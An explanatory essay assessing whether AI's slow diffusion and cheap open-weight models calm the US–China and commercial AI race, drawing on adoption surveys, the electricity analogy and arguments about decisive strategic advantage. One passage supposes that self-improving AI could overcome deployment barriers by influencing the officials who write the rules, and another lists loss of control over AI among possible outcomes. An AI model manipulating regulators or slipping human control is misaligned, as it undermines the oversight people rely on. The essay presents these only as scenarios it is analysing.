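# Does AI's slow spread through the economy mean that cheap open models calm the AI race?

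## The claim and its four premises

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models, and they are very expensive to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them. These companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

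Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, run it and alter it, usually without paying its maker. These are open-weight models, or open models, though people often call them "open source". Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are prominent builders of them. According to Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), closed developers have led for years, but open models may now be no more than a few months behind. This delay is the open-model lag. Some companies build both open and closed models. OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, in 2025, partly because it was weaker than OpenAI's own closed systems, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

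Many people describe AI development as a race. Racing means spending more, moving faster or taking fewer precautions to stay ahead of rivals. Scholars have often used narrower definitions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that cut corners on safety to win. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's older definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries. Military AI spending in 2021 was far too small to meet that definition. The choice of definition matters because a developer short of money might race less in terms of spending but more in terms of skipping safety tests.

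The prize is what a developer or state expects to gain by being ahead. It can be commercial (profit) or strategic (military or political power). The most extreme strategic prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the firms, institutions and households that use it. Commoditization is the process by which rival models become interchangeable, so that buyers choose on price.

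### The argument and where it could fail

The claim that cheap open models calm the race rests on four premises.

1. The adoption premise: AI's value arrives through adoption, over years or decades.
2. The no-dominance premise: being first gives no decisive strategic advantage.
3. The open-model premise: the prize is therefore commercial, and open models remove most of it.
4. The slowdown premise: developers slow down when the prize shrinks.

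The adoption premise comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who set out the normal technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. If adoption is faster than they expect, a short lead could be worth a lot. Suppose open models trail the leader by six months. If customers need ten years to build a new model's abilities into their work, the leader is the only one offering those abilities for a twentieth of that time. If customers need only six months, the leader is the only one offering them for the whole period.

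Evidence against the premise would be firms or agencies getting much more done within months of a model's release, in work where mistakes have serious consequences. High benchmark scores would not count against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that their forecast of slow impact is compatible with rapid technical progress, and that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one.

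Without the no-dominance premise, the price of AI hardly matters. A government that expects lasting supremacy from being first will pay for it even if no one can sell the resulting model at a profit. A growing lead, or a capability that rivals can't counter, would be a warning sign that the premise is false. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* separates the claim that AI could in principle confer a decisive advantage from the easily confused claim that a given state, such as the United States, could actually get one. The argument for calm can still hold if the first claim is true, provided the second is false.

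The open-model premise has a gap even if nobody can dominate. Its "therefore" moves from "no decisive advantage" to "a commercial prize", but an advantage can matter strategically without being decisive. States compete to build better fighter jets, for example, even though a better jet does not let a country rule the world.

The open-model premise fails if leading developers keep their prices and margins while nearly equal models are free to download, or if they profit from something other than the model. History gives some reason to expect this, since normal technologies such as the railway have made their owners very rich. The journalist Derek Thompson, describing the normal technology view, notes that winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies are also normal consequences of new technology.

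The slowdown premise could be false even if the other three are true. The race could continue because a company that loses its margin may work harder to get it back. Rising spending and faster releases after a strong open model appears would, on their own, be only weak evidence of this, since companies also spend more when demand grows.

### Who won electricity?

Scott Alexander made an early case for the no-dominance premise in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten written before GPT-5 was released. He was answering people who opposed any delay to AI because China might then win. He asked readers to suppose that AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race, he wrote, since he got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, America gained no special advantage, and every developed country now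 has electricity. Similarly, Benz and Ford founded car companies that still matter, but Toyota and Tesla, which came later, matter too.

Alexander grants that even a brief monopoly on nuclear weapons mattered, because a country either had them or had only ordinary bombs. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. A country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, just as America's rivals had somewhat less stealthy planes.

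The comparison fails in a fast takeoff, where AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes impossible to close overnight. Alexander was sceptical of this, because computing power often limits progress. His main complaint was that people dismissed worries about controlling AI by saying it was just another technology, then said the race was too urgent to allow for safety work. These positions conflict, because losing the race is survivable if AI is just another technology, and the control problem is the main concern if it isn't.

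His examples are good evidence against lasting dominance. They are much weaker evidence that the prize is small, since by his own account Edison, Ford and Gates all got rich, and the hope of doing the same is enough to make companies race. The claim that the balance of power did not change is also disputable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, with large effects on their power and growth. So perhaps a country could win the electricity race after all, by using electricity better than its rivals.

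### The "no moat" memo

Alexander's post doesn't discuss open models. The classic text on them is a leaked document by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad said that they had verified the document, that it gave one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called its origins vague but thought that it looked real and that its analysis was sound regardless of who wrote it.

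Two months earlier, someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model from Meta. Amateurs and academics began adapting it within days. Many used low-rank adaptation, which stores changes to a model's weights in a form up to several thousand times smaller than the full set. That cut the cost of customizing a model to about $100. One university team spent that much on a chatbot called Koala. In more than half of its comparisons with ChatGPT, users preferred Koala or had no preference.

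The Google researcher concluded that the company had "no secret sauce". Its staff kept taking what they knew to competitors, and outsiders could now afford to do their own research. The researcher predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's.

Some of this evidence was weak. A preference test measures how much readers like an answer, which is a poor guide to whether a model can do difficult work. Vicuna, another of the cheap chatbots, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so part of its quality came from the closed model it was meant to match. More than three years later, according to Fortune, closed developers still lead, though not by much. The memo's business advice also weakens the case that open models calm the race. The researcher wanted Google to compete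 in a different way, by publishing small models and owning the platform on which others build, as it had with Chrome and Android.

### Commoditization after DeepSeek

The worry returned in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 model alarmed investors. Two months later, in the Tech Policy Press essay *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, Trent Kannegieter (2025) examined what would happen if frontier models became a commodity like corn or crude oil.

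He saw two ways this could happen. Open models could catch up with closed ones, or closed developers could keep matching each other, whether through good engineering or by copying. The second way doesn't require open models, so falling prices don't prove that open models caused them. Either way, no firm can keep a better product than its rivals. A newcomer with lower training costs has less to recoup and charges less, and the others have to follow or lose customers. This hurts companies whose valuations depend on recovering training costs by selling access.

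Kannegieter did not think this had happened yet. DeepSeek's famous training cost of about $6 million covered only the computing for one stage of training, and analysts put its spending on hardware at many hundreds of millions. He expected the profit to move rather than disappear, going "up the stack", into applications built on models, and "down the stack", into chips, data centres and tools. He suggested reading OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion plan for data centres, as a hedge against commoditization. If he was right, the fear of losing the model business was a reason to spend more.

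Kannegieter was more pessimistic about precautions. A developer's safety rules bind only the people who use its models, and if a dozen suppliers offer the same thing, a user who dislikes one company's rules can go elsewhere. Voluntary agreements also get harder as the number of companies grows, so governments would have to regulate. He saw an opening for diplomacy, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have powerful models without safeguards. But he ended by suggesting that "perhaps the right strategy is just to build faster", with a state-backed effort like the Manhattan Project. He accepted much of the open-model premise, but his conclusion was close to the opposite of the slowdown premise.

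### Who holds which premise

No author appears to have defended all four premises together. The argument combines claims by different people, several of whom reject other parts of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the adoption premise, but their remedy for racing is regulation. Companies cut corners on safety when someone else bears the cost, they argue, and stop when the law makes them bear it themselves. They favour open models because these spread power and make society more resilient, and they leave military AI out of their analysis altogether. Narayanan also doubts the open-model premise in its simple form. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), expect developers to escape the commodity trap by moving into products, at the risk of locking in their customers. (Akash Kapur is a different person from Sayash Kapoor.)

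*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the adoption premise, that advanced AI will be slow to spread. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances quickly to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this reply to Scott Alexander. The reply does not contradict his electricity post, which said only what follows if AI is an ordinary technology, but he does not support the whole argument.

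Support for the no-dominance premise is broader. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing, and that digital capabilities should spread faster than weapons did. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise predicts several winners, with benchmark leads changing hands monthly, though it still predicts a long contest over whose platforms the world adopts. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) observed in July that the top developers overtake each other every month or two and that none has a sustainable lead. His observation supports the premise but makes the conclusion look doubtful, because companies that keep overtaking each other are plainly still racing.

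Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* partly supports the open-model premise. It argues that open models limit what frontier developers can charge, so most of the new value goes to users, but that developers may still turn a profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected open models to fall behind because nearly all the important advances now happen inside the leading companies. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes him to criticize him for treating open models as a side note.

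The slowdown premise has the fewest defenders. The investor Tomasz Tunguz accepts that open models copy closed ones and squeeze their margins, but he thinks this competition keeps the race fast. The LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* comes closest to defending the premise, using a simple economic model with a single closed developer. Let *f*(*x*) be what a customer would pay per day for an AI model that cost *x* to train. If the best open model cost *x* and the closed one cost *y*, the developer can charge only the difference, *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), so a better open model reduces its revenue. But upgrading to a still costlier model, *z*, would add *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*), which doesn't depend on *x*. Under these assumptions, an open release weakens the case for the next upgrade only when the developer expects open models to overtake what it already sells.

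Commenters on the post raised two further problems. Founders tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed, so bad news about profits may take a long time to slow them down. And a government that had considered itself too far behind might learn enough from a good open model to start competing seriously.

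## Why AI's value arrives through adoption

A better AI model changes little by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms have to reorganize their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor base the adoption premise on these steps. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its use rather than its development, and that better models alone won't remove the limits on how fast each step can happen.

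### Four steps and their speed limits

Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute takes its terms from the classic theory of how innovations spread. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, and innovation means turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the spread that follows. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organizations and laws change to suit it.

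| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Experiments on how much a product helps its users | Unreliable models, the work of finishing a product, the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
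| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizational change, laws and norms |

Herding means that researchers crowd around fashionable ideas. For example, the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers, so the rapid growth in AI papers may not speed up progress much. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow impact doesn't depend on this limit on progress.

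The limits on innovation matter more. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions, and a model that is usually right can still be useless where one mistake does serious harm. Developers also have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better cars drove in more realistic conditions and collected better data, but it took over two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little each round. Not every product faces this limit. For example, language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app.

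Safety concerns also slow adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as scoring criminal or insurance risk, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. The software company Epic built a more ambitious tool to predict sepsis. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

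Adaptation is the least predictable step, because it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of the delay in replacing it. They also observe that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work. AI often speeds up those parts further, while the bottleneck is a regulation or some other outside constraint.

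### Fifty years to electrify the factory

Electricity is the main historical model for this view. Thomas Edison developed his lamp in 1879 and opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. The Niagara transmission line, which *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) treats as electricity's first usable product, followed in 1896. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, quote Jeffrey Ding's estimate that more than five decades passed between the key innovations in electricity and a significant change in manufacturing productivity.

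The reason was the design of the factory. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. An owner who swapped the engine for an electric motor but kept the shaft gained little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That change required new buildings, new skills and cheap power from central utilities, which, as Ding points out, depended on the steam turbine.

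Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Paul David drew the parallel between electric factories and computers in 1990. According to *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banks, he found that decades of complementary investment were needed before the gains arrived. The paper also cites Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found that firms that combined computers with decentralized decision-making gained three to five times as much productivity as firms that only bought the technology.

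AI may move through these stages faster. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* estimates that the first usable product came 14 years after the breakthrough for electricity and six years after it for both computing and AI. The dates are debatable, since the paper's first usable AI product is GPT-2, a 2019 research model that was hardly a product. Even by these dates, the spread of AI at work looks fast but not unprecedented.

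The electricity analogy can also make AI look more certain to pay off than it is. The economist Krugman accepts electricity as a good precedent but gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the later information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarizes work by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on why the early statistics are hard to interpret. Firms first spend money and time redesigning their work, and the gains show up later. We would therefore expect weak productivity figures in the early years whether AI turns out to be as transformative as electricity or a disappointment.

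### Ding's theory of how countries gain

Ding applied this history to competition between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's total gain from a general-purpose technology depends on how many of its firms can put it to use, because the gains come from many industries at once. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he found that past shifts in great-power competition favoured the nation that built the institutions to spread a technology widely, whether or not it had pioneered the technology.

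One of his cases is chemistry in the late nineteenth century. Germany was ahead of the United States in invention, but America caught up by training more chemical engineers, who applied European breakthroughs in one industry after another. Schneider and Mittelsteadt similarly argue that America outcompeted Japan in computing by training software and hardware engineers and attracting talent from abroad.

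The theory supports the view that a lead in models is worth less than it seems. If a rival can learn a method within months, the scarce resource is people who know how to use it in a hospital or a steel mill. But the evidence for the theory is limited, because great powers have risen and fallen only a few times since the first industrial revolution, and America differed from Germany in much more than its supply of engineers. The theory also concerns economic growth over decades, so it is little help in judging a technology that a single agency could use against a rival immediately. Nor does it imply that countries will stop competing, and Schneider and Mittelsteadt use it to advise Washington on how to win.

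### How many firms use AI

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, surveys should show many people trying AI and few firms changing much because of it. The best American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to a National Academies document, the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels and asks each to respond once every 12 weeks for a year.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticized this wording for keeping the official rate between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. Spending data from Ramp, a financial technology company, showed that 46.6% of its own business customers were paying for AI. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the rate was about 18% at the end of the year, according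 to the Federal Reserve (2026). Most of the increase probably came from the new wording, since the rate had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in a year under the old question.

The question has not changed since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December and early May, and that 20% to 23% over the same period expected to be using it within six months. By July the rate was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. So adoption rose by about four percentage points in eight months. At that pace AI would take more than a decade to reach every firm, though technologies rarely spread at a constant pace.

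AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. In early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 39.7% of firms in the information sector. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, use had not changed significantly since December. The survey counts a two-person shop the same as a giant retailer, so the headline rate understates the share of people who work for a company that uses AI.

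Workers have also adopted AI ahead of their employers, as they did with electricity and the personal computer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Adoption varies even more between countries than between firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at over 50% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and under 10% in many poorer economies.

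Some surveys produce much higher numbers. For a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, researchers asked executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether they used any kind of AI, and 69% did, according to Klement's *High hopes*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 small-business owners surveyed by Goldman Sachs used AI. These owners had all been through the bank's business training programme, and people who sign up for such a course are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

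Adoption looks much less impressive in these surveys when measured by how deeply firms use AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that 28% never used it. Of these executives, 89% said AI had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and on average they reported that it had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

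Those executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so their answers can't reflect this year's growth in the use of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, covers that growth. The share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. So far, this sharp rise in adoption has had no visible payoff, which fits the electricity story.

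### Software as the test case

Slow diffusion should be hardest to find in software, because AI is better at coding than at most other work, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine software for that reason in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can use. MIT Sloan's summary of the research says that overall coding activity rose by up to 180% and that downloads did not rise to match. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the researchers concluded that the bottleneck was moving from writing code to reviewing, integrating and distributing it.

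Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its failures. AI has compressed the middle layer. In an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan estimated that each layer accounts for about a third of the work.

That estimate limits the possible gains. If AI made the coding instant and left the other two layers alone, a project would take two-thirds of the time, and a team could finish at most 50% more projects. If AI made the coding eight times faster, a project would take 2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 8), or about 71% of the time, for 41% more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured 30%, which is not far below that. The comparison is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of speed, but it shows how a very large gain on one task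 can become a modest gain in finished work.

By the same arithmetic, the pattern would break if AI also halved the time for deciding and delivering, because output would then triple. Mounk pressed Narayanan on why new companies designed around AI might not hand over much of that human judgment within three, five or ten years. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human decisions will move up to harder questions as AI takes over the easier ones, because a decision that any firm can delegate to AI no longer gives any of them an edge. They also think societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms.

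The second half of that answer is partly a recommendation. A company under pressure from rivals might decide to check less, and the authors admit that nobody has good data on how often firms already let AI do high-stakes work with poor supervision. A 30% rise in output is also substantial, and it would be extraordinary if it spread to most other industries in a few years.

### The dispute over speed

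Other evidence suggests that AI is spreading very fast. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and the leading developers' revenues are growing at a rate few companies have matched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that American adults have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet.

Narayanan does not accept that technology adoption is getting faster. He told the *Hard Fork* podcast that people who used generative AI did so for only about an hour per working week (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The survey behind the comparison with personal computers found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Computers also cost far more than chatbots, so people had a good reason to wait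 before buying one.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the mistake as confusing deployment with diffusion. A developer can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A well-known chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They argue that this growth reflects early users' curiosity, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganize their work.

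The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not slow institutions such as hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. Language models spread this way because they are general and somewhat humanlike, so a doctor can consult one as a lawyer would consult a paralegal. Hours of use are also a poor measure of adoption, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

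Narayanan and Kapoor cite different figures for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The two sides count different things. Asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan might prevent a serious mistake, but it doesn't let the hospital treat many more patients.

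The reply also predicted that adoption would never fall below the figures it gave, but use at work has been less steady. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites research by Jon Hartley and colleagues in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. In a different survey, the share of adults using it at work every day rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. But Allen's data show the strongest growth in work use at the end of 2025, so the fall may have been brief or a quirk of one survey.

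The deeper disagreement is about who has to adopt AI for it to matter. The AI Futures scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI developers, governments and the armed forces. Developers are skilled users who face little regulation, so the usual barriers hardly apply to them. If they used AI to build much better AI, the better AI could help overcome the remaining barriers, for example by influencing the officials who write the rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a related argument that advanced systems might learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, in which case the history of electricity would be no guide to how AI spreads.

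Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the barriers lie outside the technology. An AI system can't remove a liability law or a hospital's approval process by improving its own design. This argument is convincing for hospitals but much weaker for a developer using AI in its own research, which has no outside customer to persuade. The surveys can't settle the matter either, because they measure the spread of tools that people must fit into their work and may reveal little about a system that could do the fitting itself.

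### What slow adoption does to the value of a lead

Slow adoption reduces the value of a temporary lead more than proportionally. Suppose that a lead lasts for time *L*, that customers take time *T* to adopt a new model's abilities fully, with *L* no longer than *T*, and that adoption rises in a straight line. By the end of the lead, a fraction *L*/*T* of customers have adopted the model, and the average over the lead is half that. The lead therefore accounts for (*L*/*T*)² of the value created over the whole adoption period. For a six-month lead, that share is 1/400 if adoption takes ten years and a quarter if it takes one year.

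This is the best argument that slow adoption supports the case for calm. If an open model arrived six months late, nearly all customers would still be undecided. But the calculation assumes that customers are free to leave. If everyone who signs up during the lead stays for good, the leader keeps *L*/*T* of the market, or a twentieth in the slow case, which is 20 times the 1/400 figure.

It also treats the lead as a single event, whereas a developer might stay six months ahead year after year. A firm may need a decade to rebuild its work around AI, but once it has done so it may be able to switch to a better model in days. The leader's sales then depend on how quickly firms upgrade, which could be much faster than AI's spread through the economy. Developers can also make upgrading faster. After many ChatGPT users ignored the slower reasoning models, OpenAI made GPT-5 choose between models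 automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. As more firms finish adapting, a short lead could become more valuable, even if the economy is still decades from full adoption.

The incentive to race also depends on what developers expect. A company that believes the AI Futures Project's forecast of a fast takeoff will race even if Narayanan and Kapoor turn out to be right that AI spreads slowly.

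Finally, a technology that spreads slowly can still be dangerous. The post *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI resembles past technologies. For the race, the important exceptions are uses that need very few adopters. An intelligence agency that uses AI to find a new way into a rival's computer networks doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganize.

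## Whether being first gives a decisive advantage

Slow adoption of AI reduces the profit from a short lead, but a government may want that lead for war or spying. So the premise that being first gives no decisive advantage must be tested separately from the claim that adoption is slow.

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, must be large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. A country could stay ahead for decades, grow rich from its lead and win a war or two without coming close to that. People who think AI could provide such an advantage usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people at most mental tasks, is a weaker candidate.

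The idea that being first gives a decisive advantage has shaped policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips to slow it down and keep it from reaching AGI first.

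### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that being first would be decisive in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, inventing weapons day and night. They could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. The first country to have them would also gain robot factories to mass-produce the weapons, as well as hacking tools that could cripple an enemy's forces.

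Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

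The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up military technology. Suppose AI makes it advance *k* times as fast. A country that trails by *L* years is then *kL* years of ordinary progress behind. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, *k* is 10, and a lead of two to three years would match the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years. A lead of six months would need a *k* of 40 to 60. If AI doesn't speed up weapons development at all, *k* is 1 and a two-year lead is worth two years, as in Scott Alexander's stealth bomber example.

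Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, where AI rapidly improves itself. The leader could have AI far beyond human level while its rivals' AI is still roughly human-level, and superhuman hacking alone might then shut down older militaries.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would defeat those too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of 300 missiles. But if the 300 missiles had been nuclear warheads, three would have gotten through at that rate. This is the most speculative part of his argument, and it requires a nearly perfect defense.

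Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind this argument to see where they lead. They explain that if AI improved an army gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity. Those states could also see the danger coming and use force or threats to stop it. A decisive advantage therefore requires a fast jump in ability, which the leader has to turn into military power, including power over nuclear forces, before rivals can copy it or intervene.

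### How quickly rivals can copy

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that being first gives a decisive advantage. They point out that hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work for private companies rather than government laboratories, so nobody can keep secrets on that scale. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones and don't expect America's lead to last.

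*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives a good example. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Rivals can also copy more directly through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

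Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies don't leak like this. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of making the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades. Their advantage comes from factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only on the job. AI advances, by contrast, spread through papers, paid access to models and researchers who change employers.

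The lithography example deserves more weight, because frontier AI runs on advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson themselves think that America's lead before o1 rested largely on computing power, and that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. If computing power became the main constraint again, a lead could last much longer.

The o1 case also depended on OpenAI releasing its model. A developer that kept its best system for internal use would give rivals no proof that a new method works and no outputs to train on, so they would have to rely on leaks, departing staff and spies. A four-month delay also isn't safe if *k* is large, because at ten times the ordinary pace it equals more than three years of weapons development.

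Aschenbrenner agrees that secrets leak. He thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished model, letting China launch its own intelligence explosion. He concluded that American laboratories had to improve their security drastically. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that they could, since the Soviet Union got key information even from the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs.

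### Turning a better model into power

Copying a better model wouldn't matter much if the model gave its owner little power. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which depends on what people let it do. For example, a model that could plan a military campaign couldn't carry it out unless someone gave it control of an army.

They also think the atomic bomb is a misleading comparison for AGI. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it had an immediate effect on the war. They expect no clear moment when AGI arrives and no immediate effect when it does. Like Ding, they care more about which country makes better use of AI. In 2025 they thought America's real advantage was its lead over China in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training.

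CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a middle position. CNAS, a Washington think tank, supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then asks how it would affect America and China. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The country that had it would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this wouldn't work. CNAS considers five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

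- faster economic growth
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- a loss of control over AI
- political upheaval.

The fourth would probably hurt the country that got there first, and the fifth could too. Yet CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China. That advice makes sense only if being behind would be harmful and catching up would be possible.

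Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a lead of a few months is critical, and Narayanan called talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI "deeply misguided" in the Capitalisn't interview *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*. But they don't say that America and China are competing only for profit. Their case against the importance of a short lead is mainly about productivity, so it has little bearing on what an intelligence agency could do with such a lead.

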